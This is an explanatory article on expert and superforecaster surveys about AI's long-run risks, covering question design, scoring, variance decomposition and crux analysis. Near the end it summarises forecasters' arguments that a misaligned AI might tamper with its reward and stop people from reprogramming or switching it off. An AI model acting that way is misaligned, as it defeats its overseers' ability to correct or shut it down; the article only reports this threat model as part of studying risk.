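# Why forecasters disagree about AI's long-run effects on extinction risk, science and autocratic rule

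## The forecasting exercises and the questions they ask

Long-run forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) are probabilities assigned to its possible effects, such as human extinction before 2100 or the spread of authoritarian government by 2040. Individual philosophers and researchers have published such forecasts for years. Since 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an organisation that studies prediction, has collected them on a larger scale from specialists in AI and neighbouring fields and from "superforecasters", generalists who have forecast short-run political and economic questions with high accuracy. Most of the evidence about why informed people disagree comes from three of its projects: a tournament in 2022, a structured debate in 2023 and a panel that has answered regular surveys since 2025. The question wording and the respondents changed between projects, so a percentage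 from any of them is hard to interpret without knowing what was asked and who answered.

### Probabilities that nobody can check yet

A probability forecast is a number from 0% to 100% for how likely someone thinks an event is. For events that recur, the number can be read as a frequency, so it should rain on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Human extinction doesn't recur, so a forecaster who gives it a 1% chance by 2100 is stating a degree of belief. They are roughly as confident that it will happen as they would be of drawing the one marked ball from an urn of a hundred.

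There are good ways to grade such beliefs on short-run questions. A common one is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave 80% to an event that then happened scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, while someone who gave it 30% scores 0.49. The rule is "proper", meaning forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe.

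Scoring forecasts against outcomes doesn't help much with extinction by 2100. Most of today's forecasters will be dead by then, and if humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to do the scoring. If humanity survives, the scores on this single question will barely separate forecasts that differ eightfold, since a forecast of 3% gets a penalty of 0.0009 and a forecast of 0.38% gets about 0.00001.

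Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) describe a trade-off between rigour and relevance in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. Questions about the next year or two can be scored exactly but may have little bearing on a disaster decades away. The Forecasting Research Institute has graded 38 short-run questions from the 2022 tournament that resolved by mid-2025, while the questions about 2050 and 2100 remain ungraded. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues point out in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that most of what researchers know about forecasting skill comes from geopolitical questions with horizons of two years or less.

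Since nobody can yet say whose answer was best, studies usually report the median, the answer with half the group above it and half below. When answers range over many powers of ten, a few high ones can largely determine the mean. In the 2023 debate, the 11 participants with low estimates began with probabilities of an AI-caused existential catastrophe that ran from 0.0000001% to 3%. Their median was 0.1% and their mean was 0.54%, about half of which came from a single answer of 3%. The median is less affected by extreme answers, but a reader who sees only "0.1%" cannot tell that someone in the group gave a probability thirty times higher.

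### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 of them experts. (Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reverses these counts, but the accompanying table has 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, so there must have been more than 80.) Only 32 of the experts worked on AI, so the tournament's "domain expert" medians on AI rest on about 30 answers. Another 12 experts worked on biological risks, 12 on nuclear risks and 9 on climate, and 15 studied long-run dangers to humanity in general.

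The psychologist Philip Tetlock's research team had advertised the event, in *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, as a way to get both accurate forecasts and good explanations of them. Participants worked through four stages. They first made individual forecasts and then revised them in teams, and each team wrote a rationale summarising the main arguments its members had given for their forecasts. The organisers paid prizes for good rationales because they wanted to reward explanations that persuaded other people to make more accurate forecasts.

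The organisers could not wait decades to reward accurate forecasts, so for questions about years after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, which pays forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. In the basic version that Karger and colleagues set out, organisers split highly accurate forecasters at random into two teams, and each team predicts the other's median answer. The organisers can then score forecasts about 2050 within days.

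The tournament used a variant in which participants gave their own forecast and also predicted the forecasts of the other superforecasters and of the other experts. Those whose predictions of these forecasts were closest scored highest. If the superforecasters' median on a question was 0.4%, a participant who had predicted a median of 0.5% would outscore one who had predicted 5%, whatever either of them believed about the event.

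Rewarding forecasters for predicting other people's answers may not reward accuracy. John Maynard Keynes compared investing to a newspaper contest in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will pick, and such a contest can reward guesses about fashion. Karger and colleagues use game theory to address this. They want rules that leave only one equilibrium, meaning a pattern of play from which nobody gains by departing alone. In that equilibrium, everyone studies the question and submits a best guess at what other thoughtful people will conclude. The intuition is that if those people are skilled and trying to get the answer right, the best evidence about their answer is the evidence about the event. Collusion, or a shared habit of naming some round number, would also be an equilibrium, so the rules have to make those strategies impractical or unattractive.

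Even if the rules work, the score measures how well forecasters predict opinion. Karger and colleagues call it a silver standard, compared with the gold standard of real outcomes, and Hadshar notes that there is little evidence on whether the score tracks accuracy over long periods.

### The 2023 collaboration

Experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely about AI at the end of the tournament, so the institute ran a follow-up in April and May 2023. This was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together, often under neutral moderators, to state each other's views fairly and to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

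Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had put the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament and had stood out for the quality of their rationales. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and the organisers expected all of them to put the probability of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, suggested the first candidates.

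Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a one-to-one video call with someone from the other group, where they summarised each other's positions. Their main job was to find cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's probability for 2100. Most of the answers were due by 2030. The project produced about 250 ideas for cruxes. The organisers turned 33 of them into quick questions, recommending ten minutes for each, and developed four for more careful forecasts of about an hour each.

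The group labels are slightly misleading, because several sceptics described themselves as worried about AI and regarded a 1% risk as high. The organisers chose both groups for their opinions, so the group medians describe the views of these 22 people, not of experts or superforecasters in general.

### The panel since 2025

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is a monthly survey launched in June 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that it began with 339 experts, chosen from the kind of people policymakers would be likely to consult: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people in AI policy. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in at least one year of a forecasting tournament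 run by a research agency of the US intelligence services. The rest qualified through their results on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site.

Not every member of the panel, known as LEAP, answers every survey. The second wave, on AI in science, drew 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). In the first three waves the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, so they put much less work into each question than the 2023 participants did. But the panel has far more people, covers a wider range of subjects and can repeat a question later to see whose forecasts have changed. The ninth wave, in May and June 2026, dealt with major risks. The tenth, which the institute published as *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, dealt with possible benefits.

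Many of the panel's questions are about quantities, such as the share of American working hours that AI will assist in 2030. Each person answers these with several values, including a 25th percentile (a one-in-four chance that the true value is lower), a 50th and a 75th. When Murphy and colleagues write that "the median expert" predicts 18%, they mean the median of the experts' 50th-percentile values. The median of the 25th-percentile values was 9%, so a typical expert was three-quarters sure that the share would reach at least 9%. Other experts gave quite different ranges.

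### Catastrophe and extinction

Both the tournament and the panel define a global catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and the panel measures that share against the population at the start of the period. With a population of about eight billion, that means over 800 million deaths. Alexander (2023), in *The Extinction Tournament*, doubts that anything in recorded history clearly qualifies. The Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of humanity, but over decades.

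Extinction is a much more demanding condition. The tournament's organisers asked for the probability that AI would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by 2030, 2050 and 2100. At today's population, 5,000 survivors is one person in 1.6 million. Alexander observes that bunkers, remote islands and isolated peoples in the Amazon make it hard for the population to fall that low, even after a nuclear war or a terrible pandemic.

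Hadshar reports the superforecasters' median probabilities for 2100, which show how much the answers depend on the threshold in the question. They gave a 4% chance to a global catastrophe from nuclear weapons and 2.13% to one from AI. For extinction, they gave 0.074% to nuclear weapons and 0.38% to AI. The same tournament participants therefore thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to kill almost everyone. Dividing the medians implies that about one AI catastrophe in six would end in extinction, compared with about one nuclear catastrophe in fifty-four, though these ratios are rough because the median answers may come from different people. A gap between one forecaster's probability of catastrophe and another's probability of extinction therefore mostly reflects the difference between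 the two questions.

The central question in the 2023 collaboration concerned "existential catastrophe", which Rosenberg and colleagues defined in their own way to cover both human extinction and "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse counts as unrecoverable if, starting before 2100, either annual world output stays below $1 trillion (in 2022 dollars) or the human population stays below one million, for at least a million years without a break.

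This overlaps with the tournament's definition of extinction but does not match it. If a disaster left 4,000 people alive and their descendants repopulated the planet over the next ten thousand years, that would be extinction under the tournament's definition, but not even an existential catastrophe under the collaboration's. If 900,000 people survived and the population never recovered, that would be an existential catastrophe but not extinction. Both cases are far-fetched, and probably neither changed anyone's forecast by much, but they are a reason to keep the terms separate.

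### Conditional forecasts and the progress scenarios

The collaboration depended on conditional forecasts, which are probabilities given on the assumption that something else happens. For each candidate crux, participants first said how likely the event was. They then answered a prompt that began "Conditional on this question resolving positively (by 2030)" and asked for their probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. If this conditional forecast differed a lot from their ordinary forecast of catastrophe, the crux mattered to them.

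The panel's eighth wave included a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the median expert put an 80% chance on a majority of panellists agreeing, at some point before 2100, that AGI exists. The median year was 2050, but that forecast assumes the panellists do come to agree, and conditional forecasts like this are easy to misquote.

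A forecaster who held both median views would put the chance of agreement by 2050 at 40% (half of 80%) and would reach even odds only some years later, so it would be wrong to report this as "experts expect AGI by 2050". The panellists also settle the question by their own opinion, and they might be mistaken or divided about what AI can do.

The most common assumption in the panel's questions on long-run effects concerns the speed of AI progress up to 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) summarises the slow progress scenario as one where AI is "merely a capable assistant to human workers", and the rapid scenario as one where AI systems "can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks". A moderate scenario falls between them. As first worded in 2025, the rapid scenario included AI that independently finds new cures for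 cancer and compresses years of research into days or weeks.

The scenarios fix the state of AI in 2030 and leave everything after that open. A forecaster who assumes slow progress to 2030 may still expect AI to overtake people in the 2040s. Their probability of catastrophe by 2100 in the slow scenario can therefore include the risk from powerful AI that arrives after 2030, and the difference between the two scenarios shows only how much risk faster progress this decade would add.

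### Survival, science and autocratic rule

The 2023 collaboration produced the widest gap on humanity's survival. After concerned participants and sceptics had spent two months reading each other's arguments, the median concerned participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the median sceptic's 0.12%.

The disagreement about science is within a single group. In 2025 the panel forecast what share of sales revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040 would come from drugs discovered with AI methods that became available after 2022. Murphy and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts expected about half or more, while another quarter expected less than 10%. These forecasts cover AI's share of new medicines, not whether there will be more of them.

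Autocratic rule means government that does not answer to free and fair elections. To forecast its spread, the Forecasting Research Institute's survey panel used the Democracy Index of the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company that classes countries by how democratic they are. Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, are currently in the index's "authoritarian" category. Without any assumption about the speed of AI progress, the median expert expected that number to stay about the same through 2040. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert saw a roughly 25% chance that it would reach four or more. That percentage reflects a typical expert's uncertainty and doesn't measure how much the experts disagree.

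## How disagreement between forecasters is measured

A group's forecasts can cover a wide range because each member is unsure, or because the members are fairly sure of different things. If the members debate and pool their evidence, they may come to agree with one another and still have little idea what will happen in 2040.

### Uncertainty within forecasters and disagreement between them

Suppose one forecaster expects AI to assist with 10% of working hours in some future year and another expects 20%, each with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The standard deviation is a typical distance between a person's average forecast and the outcomes they consider possible, and its square is the variance.

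To combine the two forecasts, imagine picking one of the forecasters at random and then drawing a value at random from that person's range. The spread of values drawn in this way follows a standard result in statistics, the law of total variance:

total variance = mean of the individual variances + variance of the individual means

Each forecaster's variance is 4² = 16, so the mean of the two is 16. The two averages lie 5 points either side of 15, so their variance is 5² = 25. The total variance is 41, and disagreement between the forecasters makes up 25/41 of it, or 61%. If each forecaster had a standard deviation of 8 instead, with the same ten-point gap between their averages, disagreement would make up only 28% of the total.

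For the questions in LEAP's first three waves on which experts could give a range, Murphy and colleagues fitted a curve to each expert's 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They then pooled the curves and split the variance into disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty. Across all these questions, disagreement accounted for 51% of the variance and uncertainty for 49%.

If a debate moved every expert's average forecast to the group's average but left their individual ranges as wide as before, about half the variance would remain, and the standard deviation would fall by only about 30%. For forecasts of the share of American working hours that AI will assist in 2030, the pooled standard deviation was 22 percentage points, and individual forecasters' own uncertainty accounted for 53% of the variance. Full agreement on the average would reduce the standard deviation to about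 16 points.

The raw answers to this question, without any fitted curves, show much the same thing. A quarter of the experts gave a central estimate of 9% or less, and a quarter gave 30% or more. The typical expert's own 25th and 75th percentiles were 9% and 28%. So the experts' central estimates were spread about as widely as the typical expert's own range of uncertainty.

The half-and-half split is an average, and the shares vary by question. On working hours, uncertainty within forecasters made up 65% of the variance for 2025 and 53% for 2030, so the share from disagreement grew. On the share of new-drug revenue from AI-discovered drugs, disagreement made up 59% for 2027 and 2030 but 52% for 2040. The figures also depend on which curves are used, because the 25th and 75th percentiles don't show how far the outer quarters of a person's range extend.

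A more serious limit is that the split works poorly for rare yes-or-no events. A forecast of probability p has a variance of p(1 − p). If two people's forecasts were the final medians from the 2023 debate, 20% and 0.12%, the mean of their individual variances would be about 0.081 and the variance of their two probabilities about 0.010. Disagreement would then be only 11% of the total, although one forecast is about 167 times the other. For two sceptics at 0.1% and one in a billion, it would be about 0.05%.

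The panel's result doesn't cover questions where experts gave a single probability, and they disagreed very widely on some of those. One was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000 as the most important unsolved problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts gave a probability of at least 81%, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

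### Disagreement about AI's capabilities and about their effects

Two economists might forecast annual growth of 5% and 3% because they disagree only about how likely rapid AI progress is, or only about how it would affect the economy. In the first case, both might expect 6% growth with rapid progress and 2% without it, but one gives rapid progress a 75% chance and the other gives it 25%. In the second, both might give rapid progress a 50% chance and expect 2% growth without it, but one expects 8% growth with it and the other expects 4%.

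Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) designed the survey in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* to distinguish such cases. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they collected forecasts from 69 economists, 27 people working in the AI industry, 25 in AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the invited experts completed it. The economists who completed it were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers reweighted the economists' answers to correct for experience and location.

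Respondents gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. They also forecast several quantities for 2030 and 2050, including American economic growth, labour force participation (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one) and the share of wealth held by the richest tenth of households. For the main outcomes, they gave a 10th, 50th and 90th percentile both overall and assuming rapid progress.

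That is enough to work out what each person must expect if progress is not rapid. Someone who forecasts 2.5% growth overall, gives rapid progress a 10% chance and expects 4% growth if it happens must expect about 2.3% otherwise, since 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2.33 = 2.5. The researchers did the same for variances, treating slow and moderate progress as one scenario. They left out answers that couldn't be reconciled in this way, including more than a tenth of the economists' answers on some questions.

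They then applied the law of total variance twice, first to the scenarios and then to the forecasters. This leaves four parts, two of which measure uncertainty in a single person's mind, about which scenario will happen and about the outcome within it. The other two measure disagreement between people:

disagreement about effects = variance of the forecasters' average forecasts within a scenario, averaged over the scenarios

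disagreement about capabilities = (gap between the scenarios' average outcomes)² × variance of the forecasters' probabilities of rapid progress

For the first pair of economists above, the scenarios are 4 points apart and the probabilities of 75% and 25% have a variance of 0.0625. Disagreement about capabilities is therefore 4² × 0.0625 = 1, and disagreement about effects is zero. For the second pair, disagreement about capabilities is zero. Their forecasts have a variance of 4 under rapid progress and zero without it, so disagreement about effects is the average of these variances, 2.

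The table gives the results for the 2026 survey's economists, with the two kinds of personal uncertainty added together.

| Outcome | Uncertainty within forecasters | Disagreement about effects | Disagreement about capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth, 2030 | 83.6% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| Economic growth, 2050 | 80.3% | 19.4% | 0.3% |
| Labour force participation, 2030 | 88.2% | 11.6% | 0.2% |
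| Labour force participation, 2050 | 60.2% | 39.7% | 0.2% |
| Wealth of the richest tenth, 2030 | 85.7% | 13.8% | 0.5% |
| Wealth of the richest tenth, 2050 | 80.8% | 19.0% | 0.1% |

For growth in 2030, disagreement about effects was roughly fifty times as large as disagreement about capabilities. The AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public showed the same pattern. Disagreement of any kind was also a much smaller share of the total than LEAP's 51%, perhaps partly because economic growth has a long historical record, which the survey displayed prominently. Karger and colleagues accept that respondents may have relied on that record too much.

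The economists did disagree about the technology. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. This disagreement made little difference to their growth forecasts because the typical economist expected growth in 2030 to be only about 1.3 points higher with rapid progress than with slow. Raising the chance of rapid progress from 7% to 20% would therefore add less than 0.2 points to expected growth. In the formula, too, a small gap between the scenarios keeps the capabilities part small however much people disagree about the probabilities.

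Two comparisons that don't use the fitted curves also support the finding. Economists who gave rapid progress an above-average probability forecast only slightly higher growth than the rest, and the two groups' forecasts overlapped a great deal. LEAP's members, who answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, thought rapid progress was more likely than the main sample did, but their economic forecasts were much the same.

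Cunningham had reached the opposite conclusion in 2025: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." Published work on AI and growth gives that view some support. Daron Acemoglu, one of the best-known sceptics, assumed that AI would profitably take over only a modest set of tasks in the near term, and estimated that it would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek reviewed models in which AI automates both production and research, and in some of them growth keeps accelerating. Both results could be right, given their different assumptions about AI. But these economists chose their own assumptions, whereas the survey's respondents were all asked to consider the same three scenarios.

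Respondents may have interpreted the same scenario differently. Each scenario combined progress in research, coding and robotics, so two people who both assumed rapid progress could have pictured different machines. One might also have imagined AI that barely met the definition of rapid progress, while the other imagined AI that far exceeded it. The calculation counts these differences as disagreement about AI's effects, although they are about its capabilities. Karger and colleagues think the error is small, because respondents who departed from the scenarios in their rationales mostly did so in the same direction, expecting faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

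The problem is harder to dismiss for 2050 because the scenarios stop at 2030. Two economists who expect different AI progress in the 2030s and 2040s will also appear to disagree about its effects. The 39.7% for labour force participation in 2050 probably includes a good deal of this apparent disagreement. The 2030 results are much less affected, so they are better evidence that these economists disagreed mainly about economics.

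The result may not hold for human extinction. Suppose two people agree that the risk by 2100 is 10% if AI progress is rapid and 0.1% if it isn't, but one gives rapid progress a 50% chance and the other 5%. Their overall forecasts are about 5% and 0.6%. These differ more than eightfold, even though the two people disagree only about how fast AI will progress, because here the risk is 100 times higher in one scenario than in the other. Whether real forecasters see such a large gap between the scenarios is an empirical question, and answers about economic growth can't settle it.

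The economists expected slow adoption, ageing populations and infrastructure bottlenecks to limit AI's effect on growth, but these reasons may not apply to extinction risk or autocratic rule. A disaster from one badly controlled system could happen before most firms had adopted AI. Autocratic rule depends on things the survey did not cover, such as whether a government with capable AI would use it against its opponents and whether courts or voters could stop it. Disagreement about AI's effects might still be the larger part of the disagreement on both subjects, but showing this would require forecasts of those outcomes.

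### What the answer to a crux is worth

Forecasters can know that they disagree about AI's effects without knowing what evidence to look for. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for cruxes on extinction from AI by 2100, meaning questions whose answers would change a person's forecast. A conditional tree starts with a person's current probability, branches at each crux, and ends every branch with a revised probability.

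The team interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewers asked each person for events with at least a 10% chance that would greatly change their forecast, usually at three successive dates before 2100. They noticed that people tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events over likelier but less informative ones. The team turned the suggestions into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the answer.

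To compare the questions, McCaslin and colleagues used a measure called the value of information (VOI), which combines how likely each answer is with how far it would move the forecast. For the size of a move from probability q to probability p they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

KL(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

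VOI = P(yes) × KL(forecast after yes‖forecast now) + P(no) × KL(forecast after no‖forecast now)

The result is how much someone expects their score on the extinction question to improve if they learn the answer to the crux. Their score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened.

In a hypothetical example, a sceptic puts the risk of extinction at 0.1% and gives a crux a 10% chance of resolving "yes". They would raise their forecast to 1% on a "yes" and lower it to 0% on a "no", so the crux's value of information (VOI) for them is 0.1 × 0.0141 + 0.9 × 0.0010, or about 0.0023. A concerned forecaster puts the risk at 20% and gives the same crux a 50% chance of resolving "yes". They would move to 24% on a "yes" and 16% on a "no", which gives a VOI of about 0.0050.

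By this measure the answer is worth twice as much to the concerned forecaster, even though a "yes" would multiply the sceptic's estimate by ten. The reason is that the sceptic is already almost certain and has little left to learn. McCaslin and colleagues therefore divide VOI by its maximum, the value of finding out for sure whether extinction will happen:

maximum VOI = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

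This is about 0.0079 for the sceptic and 0.50 for the concerned forecaster. The crux is worth 29% of the maximum to the sceptic and 1% to the concerned forecaster, so the ranking reverses.

Any crux that would turn the sceptic into a concerned forecaster must be an event the sceptic now thinks very unlikely. This is because a forecaster's revised probabilities, weighted by the chance of each answer, must average out to the present one. In the sceptic's case, 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 0% = 0.1%. If a "yes" has a 10% chance, a sceptic at 0.1% cannot consistently move above 1%. To move to 20% after an event, the sceptic would have to give that event a chance of no more than 0.5% today.

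A question can have a high VOI for both forecasters even though its answer may not bring their estimates closer. In the example, a "yes" raises both estimates and widens the gap between them from 19.9 percentage points to 23, although the ratio between them falls from 200-fold to 24-fold. A "no" narrows the gap to 16 points but makes the ratio infinite, because one forecaster is then at 16% and the other at zero.

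McCaslin and colleagues measure the expected change in disagreement with the value of discrimination (VOD). They first use KL divergence to calculate how much each person would gain by adopting the other's forecast if the other were right. Adding the two directions gives the disagreement, and then:

VOD = disagreement now − expected disagreement once the answer is known

A positive VOD means the two people expect to end up closer together, and a negative one means they expect to end up further apart. If they disagree about the chance of a "yes", the calculation uses the geometric mean of their odds. The sceptic's odds are 1 to 9 and the concerned forecaster's are 1 to 1, so the geometric mean is 1 to 3, a 25% chance.

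A forecast of exactly 0% makes the disagreement infinite, so in this example the sceptic moves to 0.01% on a "no" and 0.91% on a "yes", which still averages 0.1%. Disagreement is 1.10 before the answer is known. It would fall to 0.82 after a "yes" and rise to 1.21 after a "no", for an expected value of about 1.11. VOD is therefore about −0.01, so the two people should expect to remain roughly as far apart as they are today. In percentage points, however, the expected gap would shrink from 19.9 to 17.8. Whether a crux "resolves" a disagreement can therefore depend on the scale used.

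The 2023 collaboration also used VOI and VOD. Rerunning its analysis with the code in the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* repository requires installing a library for both measures.

The real cruxes scored much lower than the invented one. In the conditional-trees study, eight sceptical superforecasters spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions. The team used these quick answers, along with rankings from five people standing in for concerned experts, to choose a shorter list for forecasts of about twenty minutes each. The highest-scoring question, about AI causing large-scale deaths, scored 6.3% of the maximum for the average superforecaster. The next scored 3.6%, and no other reached 2%. Even answering the top question would leave most of a typical sceptic's small uncertainty about extinction unresolved.

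The interviews still produced better cruxes than the most popular AI questions on the public forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were worth nine times as much on average, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). This was an easy comparison, though, because most of the popular questions were not written to shed light on extinction.

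The samples were also tiny, with only four to six concerned experts answering each question, so one person could heavily affect the averages. The superforecasters all put the risk below 1%. Every question had at least one respondent who would learn little or nothing from it. The stand-ins for the concerned experts poorly predicted which questions those experts found informative, so the shorter list may have left out questions the experts would have rated highly.

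Both VOI and VOD use people's predictions of how they would change their minds. Someone who expects to raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1% after a warning sign might find the actual event less or more alarming than they expected. McCaslin and colleagues propose checking these predictions against how forecasters actually change their forecasts once the questions start to resolve in 2030.

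## Arguments over whether AI could cause human extinction

When the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament closed at the end of October 2022, its median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and its median AI expert gave it 3%. Hadshar also reports both groups' forecasts for earlier dates and for a global catastrophe. All of these forecasts were made at least a month before ChatGPT was released.

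| AI-caused outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Global catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' extinction forecast was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100. Some of the disagreement may be about timing. If one person expects dangerous systems in 2040 and another expects them in 2080, they will disagree much more about 2050 than about 2100. But small differences between tiny numbers can produce large ratios, and the gap grew from about 0.02 percentage points for 2030 to 2.6 for 2100.

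Estimates varied much more within each group than between the two groups' medians. The highest superforecaster estimate for 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. Nearly all the AI experts' estimates lay between 0.1% and near certainty, but two were far below 0.1%.

*Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* pools the answers of 163 participants, including specialists in other dangers. Seven gave exactly zero, six of them superforecasters. A zero may be a tiny number rounded down, but taken literally it is a belief that no evidence could change. The analysis excludes the zeros and converts every other answer to a constant annual risk r, so that the risk over the 78 years from 2023 to 2100 is 1 − (1 − r)⁷⁸. At the 95th percentile, r is 0.593%, or 37% by 2100. At the 5th percentile, the risk by 2100 is about one in a million.

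Participants who were good at predicting other people's forecasts, as measured by their reciprocal scores, tended to give low probabilities of extinction. Among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure, the median for extinction by 2100 was 0.088%. Among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people, it was 0.24%. If people with this skill are also more accurate about the long run, the low forecasts deserve extra weight. However, superforecasters were no better than experts at predicting the experts' answers. Their advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, who are a fairly small social group and often discuss forecasts together. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) also reports that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts, which lowers their reciprocal scores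 but is not a mistake about AI itself.

The two groups disagreed less about priorities than about probabilities. When the organisers asked participants to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among several dangers, both groups gave AI the largest share. The one exception came in the survey after the tournament. When both groups divided $50 billion in a hypothetical world that spent nothing on these dangers, superforecasters put nuclear weapons first and AI second.

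For AI to cause extinction by its own actions, someone must build systems that can overpower humanity and have aims that conflict with ours. The systems must also get the means to act, people must fail to stop them, and even the most isolated communities must die as a result. The tournament's teams argued about each of these conditions in their rationales.

### Whether systems able to overpower humanity will exist

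Forecasters who gave high probabilities of extinction pointed to recent progress in AI. One team cited GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020 that could do simple arithmetic although nobody had programmed it to. The team expected larger models to gain more abilities in the same way, perhaps including general intelligence. A member of another team listed four recent systems, for language, mathematics, programming and image generation, and thought most researchers ten years earlier would have considered any of them very unlikely by 2022.

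These forecasters relied on scaling laws, the regular improvement researchers had observed as models received more computing power and data. Sceptics expected AGI to require at least one breakthrough beyond scaling, whose timing nobody could predict, and recalled that enthusiasts such as Ray Kurzweil had made bold predictions before. One team added that governments, criminals and protesters would attack advanced systems, for instance by corrupting their training data, and might slow or even reverse progress. Past errors don't clearly favour either side, because other teams noted that progress on specific tasks had recently been faster than experts predicted.

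If people disagreed only about whether such systems would arrive, assuming their arrival should remove the disagreement. A survey after the tournament allows a rough test. Participants gave their probability of extinction assuming AGI by 2070, meaning cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or would transform the world as profoundly. The median of 78 superforecasters was 1% for extinction by 2100, up from 0.225% without the assumption. The experts' median was 6%, up from 2%. (The starting figures differ from the tournament's because only some participants answered.)

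The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption of AGI by 2070, and six times with it. Keeping that assumption but moving the deadline for extinction to 2200 gave 3% for superforecasters and 7% for experts, a ratio of just over two. Doubts about AGI therefore explain part of the gap, and differing views on how long after AGI a disaster would occur seem to explain more. If extinction without AGI is nearly impossible, the superforecasters' estimates of 1% with the assumption and 0.225% without it imply very roughly a 22% chance of AGI by 2070.

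### Whether their aims will diverge from ours

Researchers call an AI system misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. One team's AI expert explained how such a system might become dangerous through its reward, the numerical score that developers use in training. If the system comes to pursue the score itself, tampering with the score may be easier than doing the intended work. People who notice the tampering will probably try to reprogram the system or switch it off. A capable system would anticipate this, so it could protect its reward only by preventing people from interfering.

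This argument requires an AI system that values future reward and makes long-term plans to get it. The system needs no ill intent, so sceptics' objection that AI systems wouldn't have any doesn't refute the argument. But the argument would fail at its first step if training instead produced a system that does well on its tasks without such an overall goal.

Other teams described extinction as a side effect. An AI system might remove oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding. It might also cool the planet until people could no longer live on it, because computers run better in the cold. Competing AI systems might also fight over resources and wipe out humanity in the process.

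Sceptics answered that an AI might find people useful and prefer to control them rather than kill them, or might look for resources in space, where resources are far more plentiful and machines have a natural advantage. The argument about space requires every powerful AI to look there, though, and Earth's resources are nearer.

The teams also disagreed about whether safety research would solve the problem first. Optimists noted that the field was growing and that some AI systems could act as checks on others. Pessimists thought AI developers were driven by profit and might get only a few attempts to correct a powerful system. One team cited a forecasting contest on the Hypermind platform. Forecasters there had underestimated progress on most AI benchmarks but overestimated it on the only one related to safety, though a single benchmark is weak evidence that safety research is falling behind.

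### Whether people will deploy them or lose control of them

A misaligned system can do little harm if it has no access to anything important. Many sceptics expected people to recognise the danger and keep a human in charge, especially of nuclear weapons. One argued that no sensible government would put an AI in charge of them, because nuclear war has built-in delays that make fast decisions of little use, while an AI that misread a sensor could start a war by mistake.

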